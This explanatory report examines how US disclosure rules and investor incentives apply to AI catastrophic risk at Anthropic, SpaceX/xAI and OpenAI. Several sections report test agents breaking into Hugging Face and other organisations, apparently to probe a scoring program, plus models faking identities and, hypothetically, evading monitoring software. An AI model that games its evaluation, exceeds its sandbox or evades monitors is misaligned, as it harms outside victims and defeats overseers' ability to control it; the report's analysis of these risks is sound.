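# How investors and disclosure rules respond to AI safety and catastrophic risks

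## How safety information reaches investors, and what they can do with it

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must publicly disclose what matters to the investment. Investors who dislike what they read can offer less for the shares, sell them, sue or vote against management. Congress set up this system to protect investors, but it can also change how companies behave, since managers who have to publish a problem and answer for it have a reason to fix it.

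SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came under these rules for the first time in 2026. Both are frontier AI developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some leaders of such companies call the technology dangerous. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes a September essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that an extra year or two for safety research could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". Securities law has long dealt with companies that hide losses from their shareholders. A dangerous AI model is a different problem because most of the people it could hurt own no shares in the company.

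### Shares, filings and the SEC

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the federal agency that oversees the sale and trading of shares and other investments. Congress created it in 1934, after the crash of 1929 destroyed public confidence in the markets. The SEC summarizes its founding laws as requiring companies that sell securities to the public to tell the truth about their business and its risks, and requiring the brokers and exchanges that trade those securities to treat investors honestly.

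The SEC defines a share as a piece of ownership in a company, with a claim on a proportional part of its assets and profits. Most shares also let their holders vote, for instance on who sits on the board of directors. Under limited liability, shareholders are not responsible for the company's debts to the people it harms, so they can lose no more than they invested, however large the damage.

Companies make most of their legally required disclosures to investors in a few standard documents. Before its first sale of shares to the public (an initial public offering, or IPO), a company files a prospectus on Form S-1. After that, as the SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q* explains, it files an annual report on Form 10-K and shorter reports after each of the first three quarters, and its chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that the reports are accurate. The company must report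 some events sooner by filing a Form 8-K, in most cases within four business days, according to the SEC.

The law centres on material information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would probably consider important in deciding how to invest or vote. It does not require a company to disclose everything it knows, but a company may not make materially false statements or leave out a material fact if the omission makes what it does say misleading.

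Both the prospectus and the annual report contain risk factors, which are passages describing what could make the investment lose value. A reader would look there for AI dangers, but the SEC's guide notes that in practice the section covers the risks themselves and not how the company addresses them. So an investor can learn from a risk factor that a model might behave dangerously and still not know which tests it failed or how good the developer's precautions are.

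SEC staff read a prospectus to see whether its disclosures follow the rules and make sense, and they often ask for changes. The SEC warns that this review does not guarantee that the document is complete or accurate, and that the staff do not judge the merits of the investment. The review covers the text of the prospectus and does not include testing the company's AI models.

### Risks that fall on outsiders

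Catastrophic risk here means the risk of mass death, very large damage or loss of human control over AI. For example, a model could help a small group make and release a deadly virus.

A tail outcome is unlikely but would have very large consequences. Suppose AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own by operating software) had a one-in-a-thousand chance of shutting down a country's power grid for a month. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the shutdown would not happen, and the company's accounts would look the same whether or not it had taken precautions.

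An externality is a cost that a company's activity imposes on people who neither own the company nor have contracts with it. When an AI developer's agents break into an unrelated organization's computers during a test, that organization's staff have to spend time cleaning up. The expense doesn't appear in the developer's books unless someone makes the developer pay for it.

### What a safety shortfall looks like

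A safety shortfall is the gap between the precautions a developer takes and the precautions justified by the risk to everyone affected. Two incidents in 2026 illustrate this.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July. According to its own *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents were the likely attackers.

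Anthropic had a similar failure. On 30 July, the company admitted that its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* describes a series of such incidents, in which models hacked companies, created fake identities and got into government websites during testing. None of these was a catastrophe, and a careful company can have an accident. But outsiders' safety depended on the tests being contained, and containment failed at two leading developers within a few months. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private at the time, so neither had a public share price that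 could fall.

### From a shortfall to changed conduct

Investors can make a developer safer only through a series of steps, any of which can fail. First, there has to be a safety shortfall that someone inside the company knows about. A rule then has to require the company to disclose it. Investors have to respond by repricing the shares, suing, voting or selling, and the company has to change its conduct as a result.

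Even whether a shortfall exists is open to dispute. Engineers can use past collapses to judge whether a bridge is safe, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to help determine how much precaution is enough. In the week of Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. An open letter that week called the company's course a "reckless attempt to amass power", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Investors have no agreed measure for deciding between these views.

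Disclosure also depends on what a company knows. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents, and no rule can make a company disclose what it has not found out. In other cases, researchers have the information but work far from the executives who sign the filings. The information may then reach the public in another way. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, recounts that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September with a public warning that AI companies were moving quickly and irresponsibly. No filing had included this warning, and the public heard it because he resigned.

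Even if the right people know, the company may have no duty to publish the information, either because the company is private or because its lawyers conclude that the information is not material. A listed company can also meet its duty with a warning so general that it would fit any developer. Rapid reports on Form 8-K are triggered by specific events, and a slow decline in the quality of safety testing is not one of them.

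Investors who receive the information may have little reason or power to act on it:

- They will reprice the shares if they expect the shortfall to cost the company money. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question for investors was what "model misbehavior" means for whether the companies can scale. That is a question about growth, and a harm that leaves growth alone would not enter into it.
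- They can sue under securities law if the company misled them and they lost money. A company that describes a dangerous practice honestly gives them no such claim.
- They can vote, though founders hold voting control at both SpaceX and Anthropic.
- They can sell, but each seller needs a buyer, and the company keeps the money it raised in the first place.

Investor pressure that reaches management may still not improve safety, because rewriting a risk factor costs less than redesigning a test environment. Shareholders may also push for faster releases. Amodei seems to expect some of them to, since he said on the day of the listing that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure". A structure that protects managers from investors who want faster releases also protects them just as much from investors who are worried about safety.

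Safer conduct after a scandal is weak evidence that investors caused it, because companies sometimes become more careful for reasons unrelated to public shareholders. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI, which had no listed shares at the time, held back a new model in the autumn of 2026 after poor results in safety evaluations.

### Which developers the public can buy

Until 2026, stock market investors could own part of a frontier developer only by buying shares in a large technology company with many other businesses. Alphabet (the owner of Google), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had all been publicly traded for years.

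SpaceX came next, selling 555.56 million shares in June 2026 (Avcioglu, 2026, *SpaceX raises $75B in world's largest initial public offering*). It had merged with Elon Musk's xAI that February (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so buyers got an AI developer inside a much larger company. SpaceX's revenue depends largely on Starlink, its satellite internet service, according to The Straits Times' *Elon Musk's SpaceX prices record US$75 billion IPO at US$135 a share*. A safety failure at xAI would therefore affect only part of what shareholders own.

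Anthropic, a purer case, listed on 19 November. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* calls it the first frontier AI company to list, which is right only if companies with other main businesses are excluded. The offering comprised about 980 million shares. At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares that employees and others have yet to receive, according to The Tech Portal. The shares closed at about $97 on the first day, fell below the offer price at one point, and by early December stood 45% above it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*.

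The position in early December 2026 was as follows.

| Company | Public trading since | Offer price and proceeds | What the shares carry besides the company's own AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1986 | – | Software and cloud computing; some Anthropic shares |
| Amazon | 1997 | – | Retail and cloud computing; 14.7% of Anthropic |
| Alphabet | 2004, as Google | – | Search, advertising and cloud computing; 13.7% of Anthropic |
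| Meta | 2012, as Facebook | – | Social networks and advertising |
| SpaceX (with xAI) | 12 June 2026 | $135; $75 billion, later $85.7 billion | Rockets and satellite internet |
| Anthropic | 19 November 2026 | $83; $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion in a private placement | No other main business |
| OpenAI | Private | Listing put off to 2027 | – |

The SpaceX total rose because the banks that ran the sale used their option to take more shares. Amazon and Alphabet hold stakes in Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*, so people who bought shares in either company for other reasons also own a little of Anthropic.

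OpenAI filed confidentially in June to go public, then delayed the listing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune in September that "given everything happening with safety" this was an ill-advised moment to go public. If that was the reason, safety concerns kept a developer out of the system that would have made it disclose more. Money may also have been a factor. By December OpenAI had cut the target for its current private funding round from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors showed less interest than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

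### What a listing changes

Sales of shares before a listing are not registered with the SEC, so they need an exemption from the usual rules. Many exemptions bar the company from offering its shares widely. Buyers are often "accredited investors", who, according to the SEC, meet certain tests of income or wealth. These investors can bargain for information, but what they learn is not made public. The ban on fraud covers private sales too, but a private company does not have to publish regular reports that journalists, safety researchers and rivals can read.

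The public prospectus ends that privacy, but late in the process. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft to the SEC, without giving a price or number of shares. The forecasting site FutureSearch dates the public filing to 26 October in *On what date will Anthropic price its initial public offering (IPO)?* The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July therefore happened while outsiders had no official prospectus from either company. Journalists saw Anthropic's draft, which warned of "existential risks to humanity", only because a copy was circulating among investors. Trading began less than four weeks after the filing became public.

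After a company lists its shares, it files regular reports. Texas Public Radio's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026) says these reports give outsiders a view into the business that private AI companies had not had to provide. They improve safety disclosure somewhat, but the SEC designed their template around business and finance, and going public does not by itself require a developer to disclose its test results.

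Companies may soon have to disclose less. Mondaq's *The New SEC Agenda* lists a May 2026 proposal that would let companies report every six months instead of every quarter. In September, Beyoud (2026) reported in *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals* that the SEC had also moved to scrap its rule on shareholder proposals, the resolutions that shareholders put to a company's annual vote. Neither change was final by late November. In *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman expects final rules in early 2027 and doubts that all of them would outlast the present administration. The firm says that the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, wants materiality to be the only standard for disclosure, by which he means whether information is financially useful to investors. Under that standard, companies would have to disclose a danger to outsiders only if it mattered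 financially to investors.

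## When US law treats an unlikely catastrophe as material

A listed company must tell investors about a danger only if the danger is material and a rule requires disclosure. The US Supreme Court has defined materiality broadly enough to include some very unlikely events, but it has defined the duty to disclose much more narrowly. An AI developer can therefore know of a material catastrophic risk and lawfully leave it out of some filings.

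### The reasonable investor and the total mix

The definition of materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC Industries and wanted to acquire all of its assets. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the document the two companies sent shareholders before the vote omitted facts about National's control of TSC and the terms of the deal. A lower court had ruled that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important.

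The Supreme Court thought this bar was too low and required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. A fact meets this test if a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information, whether or not it would have changed anyone's vote. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who wrote the opinion, worried that under a lower bar managers afraid of lawsuits would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

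Under the total-mix test, the importance of a fact depends on what investors already know. TSC's shareholders knew that National owned 34% of the company and had nominated five of its ten directors. The Court therefore would not rule, without a trial, that they also had to be told that one National executive chaired TSC's board and another chaired its executive committee.

A developer whose prospectus already warns of existential risks could similarly argue that one more bad test result adds little. A shareholder could answer that a general warning does not reveal which model failed or how badly. The Court left most such disputes to juries because they depend on what a reasonable shareholder would infer from the facts.

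### Weighing probability against magnitude

In *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Court considered an event that might never happen, whereas the facts in the TSC case already existed at the time of the vote. Basic publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, then accepted an offer of $46 a share from Combustion Engineering. Investors who had sold their shares after the first denial sued. Basic argued that because merger talks can always collapse, they could not be material until the companies had agreed on price and structure.

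The Court refused to set a fixed cutoff. It took its test from an earlier appeals court case about Texas Gulf Sulphur, where the judges weighed the "indicated probability that the event will occur" against its expected magnitude for the company. The Court also endorsed Judge Henry Friendly's reasoning in a case where he compared a small company's sale to its "death". Friendly concluded that information about such a merger can become material earlier than information about a lesser deal, even though most early talks probably fail.

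An accident that bankrupted an AI developer would also be a kind of death for the company, so on Friendly's reasoning the risk could be material even at a low probability. The developer could not defend its silence by saying investors would overreact to a remote danger. The Court quoted another judge's complaint that such arguments assume that "investors are nitwits". A wish for secrecy would not make the information immaterial either, because the Court treated secrecy as relevant to the separate question of whether a company has a duty to disclose.

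The Court judged how likely a merger was by looking for signs of interest at the top of the company, such as board resolutions and instructions to bankers. Boards and executives can leave similar records about safety, for example when they discuss a failed test or stop a training run. These records show that the company took a risk seriously, but not how likely a catastrophe is.

### A worked example

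Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion. Each year it faces a 1% chance of an accident that would leave its shares worthless and a 60% chance of a $50 million fine. The expected yearly losses are:

- accident: 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion
- fine: 0.60 × $50 million = $30 million

The accident is 60 times less likely than the fine, but its expected cost is about 33 times higher. The fine would have to be about $1.7 billion for its expected cost to match the accident's.

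The yearly figure understates the effect on the share price, because the risk recurs every year. A simple way to value a company is to divide next year's profit by the return investors require minus the rate at which profits grow. If investors require 8% and profits grow by 4%, the company is worth profit ÷ 0.04, or 25 times profit. A constant 1% yearly chance of losing everything works roughly like an extra percentage point of required return. That lowers the company's value to profit ÷ 0.05, or 20 times profit, a drop of a fifth that most reasonable investors would consider important.

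But the result depends on the 1% figure. If the yearly chance is one in a million, the expected loss is only $100,000. The Court gave no formula for deciding from such numbers whether a risk is material. With no past AI catastrophes to count, one engineer could honestly estimate 1% and another 0.001%, and a company that prefers not to disclose the risk has an incentive to accept the lower estimate.

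The calculation also leaves out most of the harm. Under the balancing test, magnitude means the event's significance to the company that issued the shares. Because of limited liability, this developer's shareholders cannot lose more than $100 billion, so the information is no more material if the accident would do $10 trillion of damage than if it would do $100 billion.

### Small amounts and thin evidence

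Companies and their auditors have often treated errors below 5% of profit as immaterial. In Staff Accounting Bulletin 99, issued in 1999, SEC staff accepted the 5% figure as a starting point but said nobody should rely on it alone. A small misstatement can be material if, for instance, it turns a loss into a profit or hides an unlawful transaction. The bulletin deals with errors in financial statements, so it does not govern safety disclosures directly, but it does show that a company cannot dismiss the $50 million fine just because the amount is small.

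Accounting rules also draw attention to the fine. A company generally has to record a loss from a past event if the loss is probable and the company can estimate it. If the loss is only reasonably possible, the company has to describe it in the notes to its accounts. These rules cover a likely fine for past conduct but not an accident that has not happened, so the accounts can show the fine and omit the accident, even though the accident has the larger expected cost.

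Statistics on AI dangers are scarce, and a developer might argue that a few alarming test results prove nothing. Matrixx, a maker of cold remedies, made a similar argument to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011). According to the shareholders who sued, its Zicam Cold Remedy brought in about 70% of its sales. Doctors had told the company that some users had lost their sense of smell. Matrixx still told investors that it was "poised for growth" and forecast revenue growth of more than 50%, and later of 80%. After a news agency reported that the Food and Drug Administration was looking into complaints, the shares fell about 12%, from $13.55 to $11.97.

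Matrixx argued that the reports could not be material without a statistically significant number of cases. The Court unanimously disagreed, but it did not make every complaint material, since people who take a medicine can fall ill for other reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Duty to Disclose to Shareholders* (2011) explains that the Court required "something more", which could come from the source, content and context of the reports. The New York Times reported that three medical professionals and researchers had told Matrixx about more than ten patients. That was enough for the suit to go forward, though the Court had not decided whether the allegations were true.

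An AI developer therefore cannot dismiss a finding only because it rests on a few test runs. A single well-documented case of a model switching off its monitoring software could be material if experienced researchers found it and the company depends on that model for revenue. The same behaviour in an experimental model that brings in no revenue would be harder to call material. Zicam's side effect mattered to investors because it threatened the company's main product.

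### Why a company can keep a material risk to itself

A company does not always have to disclose material information. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) concerned Macquarie, whose subsidiary stored liquid commodities, including a fuel oil with about 3% sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule limiting sulphur in ships' fuel to 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers were contracting for less storage, partly because the market for the high-sulphur fuel oil was shrinking, and its shares fell by about 41%.

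Moab Partners, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), the SEC rule that bans false statements and misleading omissions of material facts. Moab argued that Macquarie had broken another SEC rule requiring it to disclose the threat, and that this violation was enough for a fraud suit.

The Court ruled unanimously against Moab's theory. It distinguished a half-truth, which tells only part of the story, from a pure omission, where the company says nothing on the subject. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a half-truth to a child admitting he had dessert without mentioning that he ate a whole cake, and a pure omission to the child saying nothing. Investors can sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a half-truth but not over a pure omission, even if a separate rule required the company to disclose the information. The SEC can still bring a case against a company that breaks its disclosure rules.

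Investors have stronger rights when they buy under a registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets them sue over a missing material fact, but only if a rule required the company to include it or its absence made something else in the filing misleading. Anthropic could therefore be sued for leaving a required material fact out of its prospectus, even if nothing it did say was misleading. Its later annual reports will not carry that risk by themselves.

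The law on half-truths gives companies a reason to say less. In the Matrixx case, the Court noted that companies can limit what they have to disclose "by controlling what they say to the market". A developer that tells investors its models stay within their authorized limits may have to reveal tests in which they did not. Unless a specific rule requires disclosure, it can avoid revealing those tests by never discussing the subject.

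### What the disclosure rules would catch

Most of the specific rules are in Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the parts of a filing outside the financial statements. Form 8-K adds rules for urgent news. The table applies four of these rules to three hypothetical events at a listed developer. In the first, a model fails a safety evaluation by giving usable instructions for making a dangerous virus. In the second, a model gets around its monitoring software. In the third, an AI agent reaches an outside network, but staff stop it before it does any damage.

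| Rule | Failed safety evaluation | Model evades monitoring | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 105 (risk factors) | The underlying risk, if material | The underlying risk, if material | The underlying risk, if material |
| Item 303 (known trends and uncertainties) | If a material effect on revenue or income is reasonably likely | If a material effect on revenue or income is reasonably likely | Rarely |
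| Item 106 (cybersecurity) | No | Perhaps, if the company's own systems are at risk | Rarely |
| Form 8-K Item 1.05 (cybersecurity incidents) | No | If it is a material incident on the company's own systems | Rarely |

**Risk factors.** Item 105 requires a company to discuss the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky. It comes closest to covering catastrophic risk because it sets no minimum probability beyond requiring that the risk be material. But a company can often comply without mentioning any particular test.

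A risk factor can become a half-truth if it presents something as a possibility after it has happened. In November 2003, Matrixx warned investors that product liability claims could hurt its business, but did not say that two customers had already sued. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it wrote that its models "could" evade monitoring when it knew that one already had. The more its business depended on that model, the stronger an investor's argument would be.

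Item 303 requires management to describe known trends or uncertainties that have had, or are "reasonably likely" to have, a material effect on revenue or income. If a failed evaluation forced a developer to delay its most important model, management might have to discuss the delay because of the lost revenue. A failed evaluation that caused no delay would probably not trigger this duty.

Item 303 is also poorly suited to tail outcomes. In 1989 guidance, the SEC said that the test from the Basic case, which balances probability and magnitude, does not apply to Item 303. Management first has to consider whether the event is reasonably likely to happen. A 1% yearly chance of losing the company could be material under the Supreme Court's test and still be too improbable for Item 303. The likely fine could pass the probability step, but at $50 million it would probably be too small.

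Item 106, which the SEC adopted in 2023, requires companies to describe each year how they manage material cybersecurity risks and how their boards oversee them. An AI developer would have to explain how it protects its computers, and might have to mention the danger that its own models pose to them. The rule would not require it to say whether a model would help someone make a biological virus, because the rule covers only cybersecurity.

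Form 8-K Item 1.05 requires a company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days after deciding that it is material, and the company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The rule defines an incident as an unauthorized occurrence, on or through the company's information systems, that jeopardizes those systems or the information in them. The definition doesn't require a human attacker, so a model that bypassed its monitor and copied secret files could trigger this requirement if the incident was material.

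This definition does not cover damage that a company's AI agents do only to someone else's systems, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. If both companies had been listed, Hugging Face would have had to consider whether to file an 8-K as the victim. OpenAI would have had a duty under Item 1.05 only if it found that the incident had also endangered systems it owned or used, and that it was material to OpenAI's own investors.

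A near miss usually falls outside all of these rules. The definition of an incident includes occurrences that only endanger data, so a company could in principle have to report one that harmed nobody. In practice, if staff stop an AI agent in time, the company has little loss to report and can easily conclude that the event was immaterial. Yet near misses are useful warnings about unlikely catastrophes, because they can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt. A company can report one voluntarily under the "Other Events" item of Form 8-K, but most managers have little reason to.

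### The reform under way

In January 2026, the SEC asked for public comments on reforming Regulation S-K. It had received more than 100 letters by July, according to *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*. Atkins told corporate governance professionals that investors struggle with today's long filings or ignore them. Some letters proposed a "materiality overlay", a general rule that would let companies omit information Regulation S-K otherwise requires if it is not material. Atkins said this "may be helpful" and noted that some of its supporters would exempt disclosures about executive pay.

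An overlay would often change little for the rules discussed above, because Items 105 and 303 and Form 8-K Item 1.05 already apply only to material risks, effects or incidents. It would matter more for requirements that apply to every company, such as Item 106's requirement to describe how the board oversees cybersecurity risk. A developer could drop that description if it decided its shareholders did not need it.

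Atkins also rejected "double materiality", under which a company would also report its effects on outsiders. His purely financial standard is narrower than the Supreme Court's wording in TSC, which refers to what a reasonable shareholder would consider important and does not say that the reason must be financial. Atkins answers that financial returns are the one interest all reasonable investors share.

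The May 2026 proposal for half-yearly reports could delay when investors hear of a problem. Companies use quarterly reports to update their discussion of trends and disclose material changes in risk factors. Under the proposal, a developer that discovered a serious weakness in January might not have to update investors in a regular report until after June. It would still have to file an 8-K for any event listed on that form, but a failed safety evaluation is not one of them.

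The SEC has also proposed to reserve its fullest disclosure requirements for companies worth more than $2 billion, up from $700 million. It estimates that the new threshold would exempt about 81% of reporting companies. Frontier developers are worth far more than $2 billion, but the proposal would also give newly public companies at least five years before the full requirements apply. The accommodations that A&O Shearman lists concern matters such as executive pay and the auditing of internal controls, so a developer that used them would not necessarily disclose less about safety.

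Another proposal could make silence riskier by letting nearly all listed companies use shelf registration, which means registering shares in advance to sell quickly later. Companies that use it generally make their periodic reports part of the registration statement. Investors who bought the new shares could then sue under Section 11 over a required fact missing from those reports, so the stricter rule could cover more of a developer's annual reports.

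In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created, recommended that companies explain what they mean by artificial intelligence and how their boards oversee its use. It also recommended that they report AI's effects on their operations and customers where those effects are material. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins replied that the agency should avoid writing detailed requirements for each new technology, and that its existing rules covered material effects.

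The committee focused mainly on companies that use AI. Its recommendation would have given investors more information about, for example, how a bank uses AI to approve loans or whether a retailer's board oversees its chatbot. The committee did not ask developers to publish failed evaluations or near misses, so adopting the recommendation would have filled few of the gaps in the table.

### Would shorter filings tell investors more?

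The argument for cutting requirements is that unimportant details hide important ones. An investor who has to read dozens of pages of routine warnings may miss the sentence about a model that escaped its test environment. Atkins said that companies often include a disclosure because a competitor has it, without checking whether it matters. He called the result a "disclosure death spiral". If developers wrote only about dangers they considered serious, readers could infer that the developer took any listed danger seriously.

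Atkins also argues that heavy requirements keep companies private, citing a 40% fall in the number of public companies over the past few decades. Private developers publish no annual reports, so a lighter rule could leave outsiders better informed if it led a developer to go public. But the cost of paperwork is unlikely to have kept frontier developers from going public. Anthropic's offering raised enough to cover extensive legal work, and Altman attributed OpenAI's delay to safety.

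Marshall's warning about an avalanche of trivia, which Atkins quoted, is also weaker support for a general overlay than it seems. Marshall's opinion in TSC set the standard for materiality, and that standard already excludes trivia. Just before the warning, he wrote that doubts about whether information is important should be resolved in favour of the shareholders whom the law protects. A general overlay would in practice leave such doubts to the company, which would decide what to omit before anyone outside could see the information.

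Those doubts are large for a catastrophic risk, because managers must estimate a tiny probability without a statistical record and may lose sales or face a lower share price if they publish a high estimate. When every company has to answer a question, investors can at least notice a missing answer and compare the others. Under an overlay, if a developer said nothing about how its board oversees a danger, investors could not tell whether it had no oversight or had decided that the subject was immaterial.

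Atkins expects market forces to supply information that investors want but the rules do not require. That already happens with financial measures that companies tailor to their own businesses. But a company has more to gain from publishing a figure that makes its growth look good than from disclosing that its model failed a test, especially if its competitors don't disclose their own failures.

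## How much of a catastrophe falls on shareholders

Even if a developer told investors everything it knew about the dangers of its models, its shareholders would have a financial reason to care about only part of the harm. Limited liability stops victims from collecting more than the company has, and a catastrophe could do far more damage than any company could pay for.

### The judgment-proof problem

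Lawyers call a person "judgment proof" if he cannot pay what a court orders him to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines how this affects people's caution. In one example, someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm treats the accident as if it could cost only $30,000, because that is all a court can take from him. In another, an electric utility with $100 million in assets could build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build the plant even if it isn't worth the risk to everyone else, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

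In Shavell's model, someone who spends x on care has an accident with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. If an accident does harm H, the best level of care for society is the one that minimizes:

x + p(x) × H

At that level, the last dollar spent on care reduces the expected harm by exactly one dollar. A person with assets A, who cares only about his average outcome, instead minimizes:

x + p(x) × A

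If someone's assets are worth less than the harm he could cause, each dollar he spends on precautions saves him less than it saves society, so he spends too little. Someone with very few assets takes no precautions at all.

A company's shareholders are in the same position even if they are rich, because limited liability prevents victims from claiming the shareholders' houses and other investments.

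### The shareholders' part of the loss

Let p be the yearly probability of a catastrophe, H the harm it would do, L the part of H that courts would make the company pay, and E the value of the company's equity, meaning all its shares together. Then the expected yearly losses are:

- shareholders: at most p × the smaller of L and E
- society: p × H

The company's liability, L, may be well below the total harm, H, because victims have to prove that the company caused their losses and some will never sue. Shareholders can also lose money when customers leave, which the formula does not include. Event studies can estimate such losses after ordinary accidents. Shareholders' total loss can never exceed the value of their equity, E.

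Now take a 1% chance of a catastrophe that does $20 trillion of damage, and assume that courts would make the company pay for all of it. Let E be $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value at its offer price with all promised shares included. The expected losses are:

- shareholders: 0.01 × $1.5 trillion = $15 billion
- society: 0.01 × $20 trillion = $200 billion

The shareholders face 7.5% of the expected harm. Suppose a precaution would eliminate the risk, but skipping it would let the company release models sooner and add 2% to the value of its equity. That 2% is worth $30 billion, twice the shareholders' expected loss. Even if a catastrophe would also wipe out the extra $30 billion, the expected value of their equity without the precaution is 0.99 × $1.53 trillion, about $14.7 billion more than the $1.5 trillion it would be worth with the precaution.

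With these numbers, shareholders gain from any shortcut that adds more than about 1% to the value of their equity. Once the harm exceeds what the company is worth, any further harm doesn't increase their expected loss, as the table shows for the same 1% risk.

| Harm | Society's expected loss | Shareholders' expected loss if courts award all of the harm | Shareholders' expected loss if courts award a tenth of the harm |
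|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | $15 billion | $15 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $20 trillion | $200 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $15 billion | $15 billion |

A very valuable company with full liability has the right incentive to prevent a $100 billion accident. A high share price therefore makes a developer's shareholders more careful, since they have more to lose. Under the formula, the gap between the harm and shareholders' losses is large only for rare, extreme outcomes, or where courts award much less than the harm.

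### Some precautions still pay

Shareholders with $1.5 trillion at stake would pay for some safety work. A testing programme that costs $5 billion and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% would save them an expected $7.5 billion, so they should want it. A further programme that costs $6 billion and cuts the chance to 0.25% would save society an expected $50 billion but shareholders only $3.75 billion, so on financial grounds they would turn it down.

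How much shareholders lose depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays whenever it causes harm, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less than due care. Shavell showed that a negligence rule can get a company with limited assets to take due care when strict liability cannot, because taking due care removes its liability altogether.

Suppose courts decide that due care requires both testing programmes. A developer that runs both spends $11 billion and owes nothing even if the accident happens. A developer that runs only the cheaper one spends $5 billion and expects to lose $7.5 billion to liability, for a total expected cost of $12.5 billion, so it is now better off running both.

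This works only if judges can determine what due care requires, and engineers do not agree on how much precaution an advanced model needs. The example also assumes that shares keep their value after a catastrophe for which the developer is not liable. If customers and governments abandoned the developer, its shareholders would lose everything whether or not it was liable, and the $6 billion programme would again cost them more than it saved.

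### What victims could collect

Victims would probably recover less than $1.5 trillion. According to the newsletter thezvi's review of Anthropic's prospectus, the company had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Its listing and the accompanying private placement raised about $107 billion more. Without subtracting what the company has spent since June, the total is about $239 billion, or 1.2% of a $20 trillion loss.

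Most of the $1.5 trillion is profit that investors expect in the future. Victims could take over the company in bankruptcy and collect those profits, but few customers would stay with a developer that had just caused a catastrophe. Other creditors would also claim a share. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, put Anthropic's cloud-computing agreements at about $450 billion over the next seven to ten years and reported that the company cannot cancel most of them.

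### Distant losses

Investors give less weight to a loss the further away it is. If they require a return of 8% a year, a loss of $1.5 trillion in 30 years is equivalent to about $149 billion today, and a 1% chance of that loss is equivalent to $1.5 billion. A government that discounts future harm at 2% a year would value a 1% chance of $20 trillion in damage, also in 30 years, at about $110 billion. These different discount rates raise the ratio of society's expected loss to shareholders' expected loss from 13 to about 74.

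This overstates the problem for a company that keeps growing, since its shareholders will have more than $1.5 trillion to lose by then. Discounting also matters less if the danger is close. At 8% a year, a loss three years away keeps about 79% of its value, so if dangerous models are only a few years away, discounting explains little of the shareholders' indifference.

### Worlds with nobody left to collect

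Payments that would arrive after human extinction add nothing to an asset's price today, assuming that people today do not care about payments to accounts without owners. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) uses the standard theory of asset prices to explain why. An asset's price is the average of its possible future payments, each weighted by how likely it is and by how much investors would value money in that situation. Someone who expects to be poor, for example, puts a high value on an extra dollar. If nobody is alive, the weight is zero.

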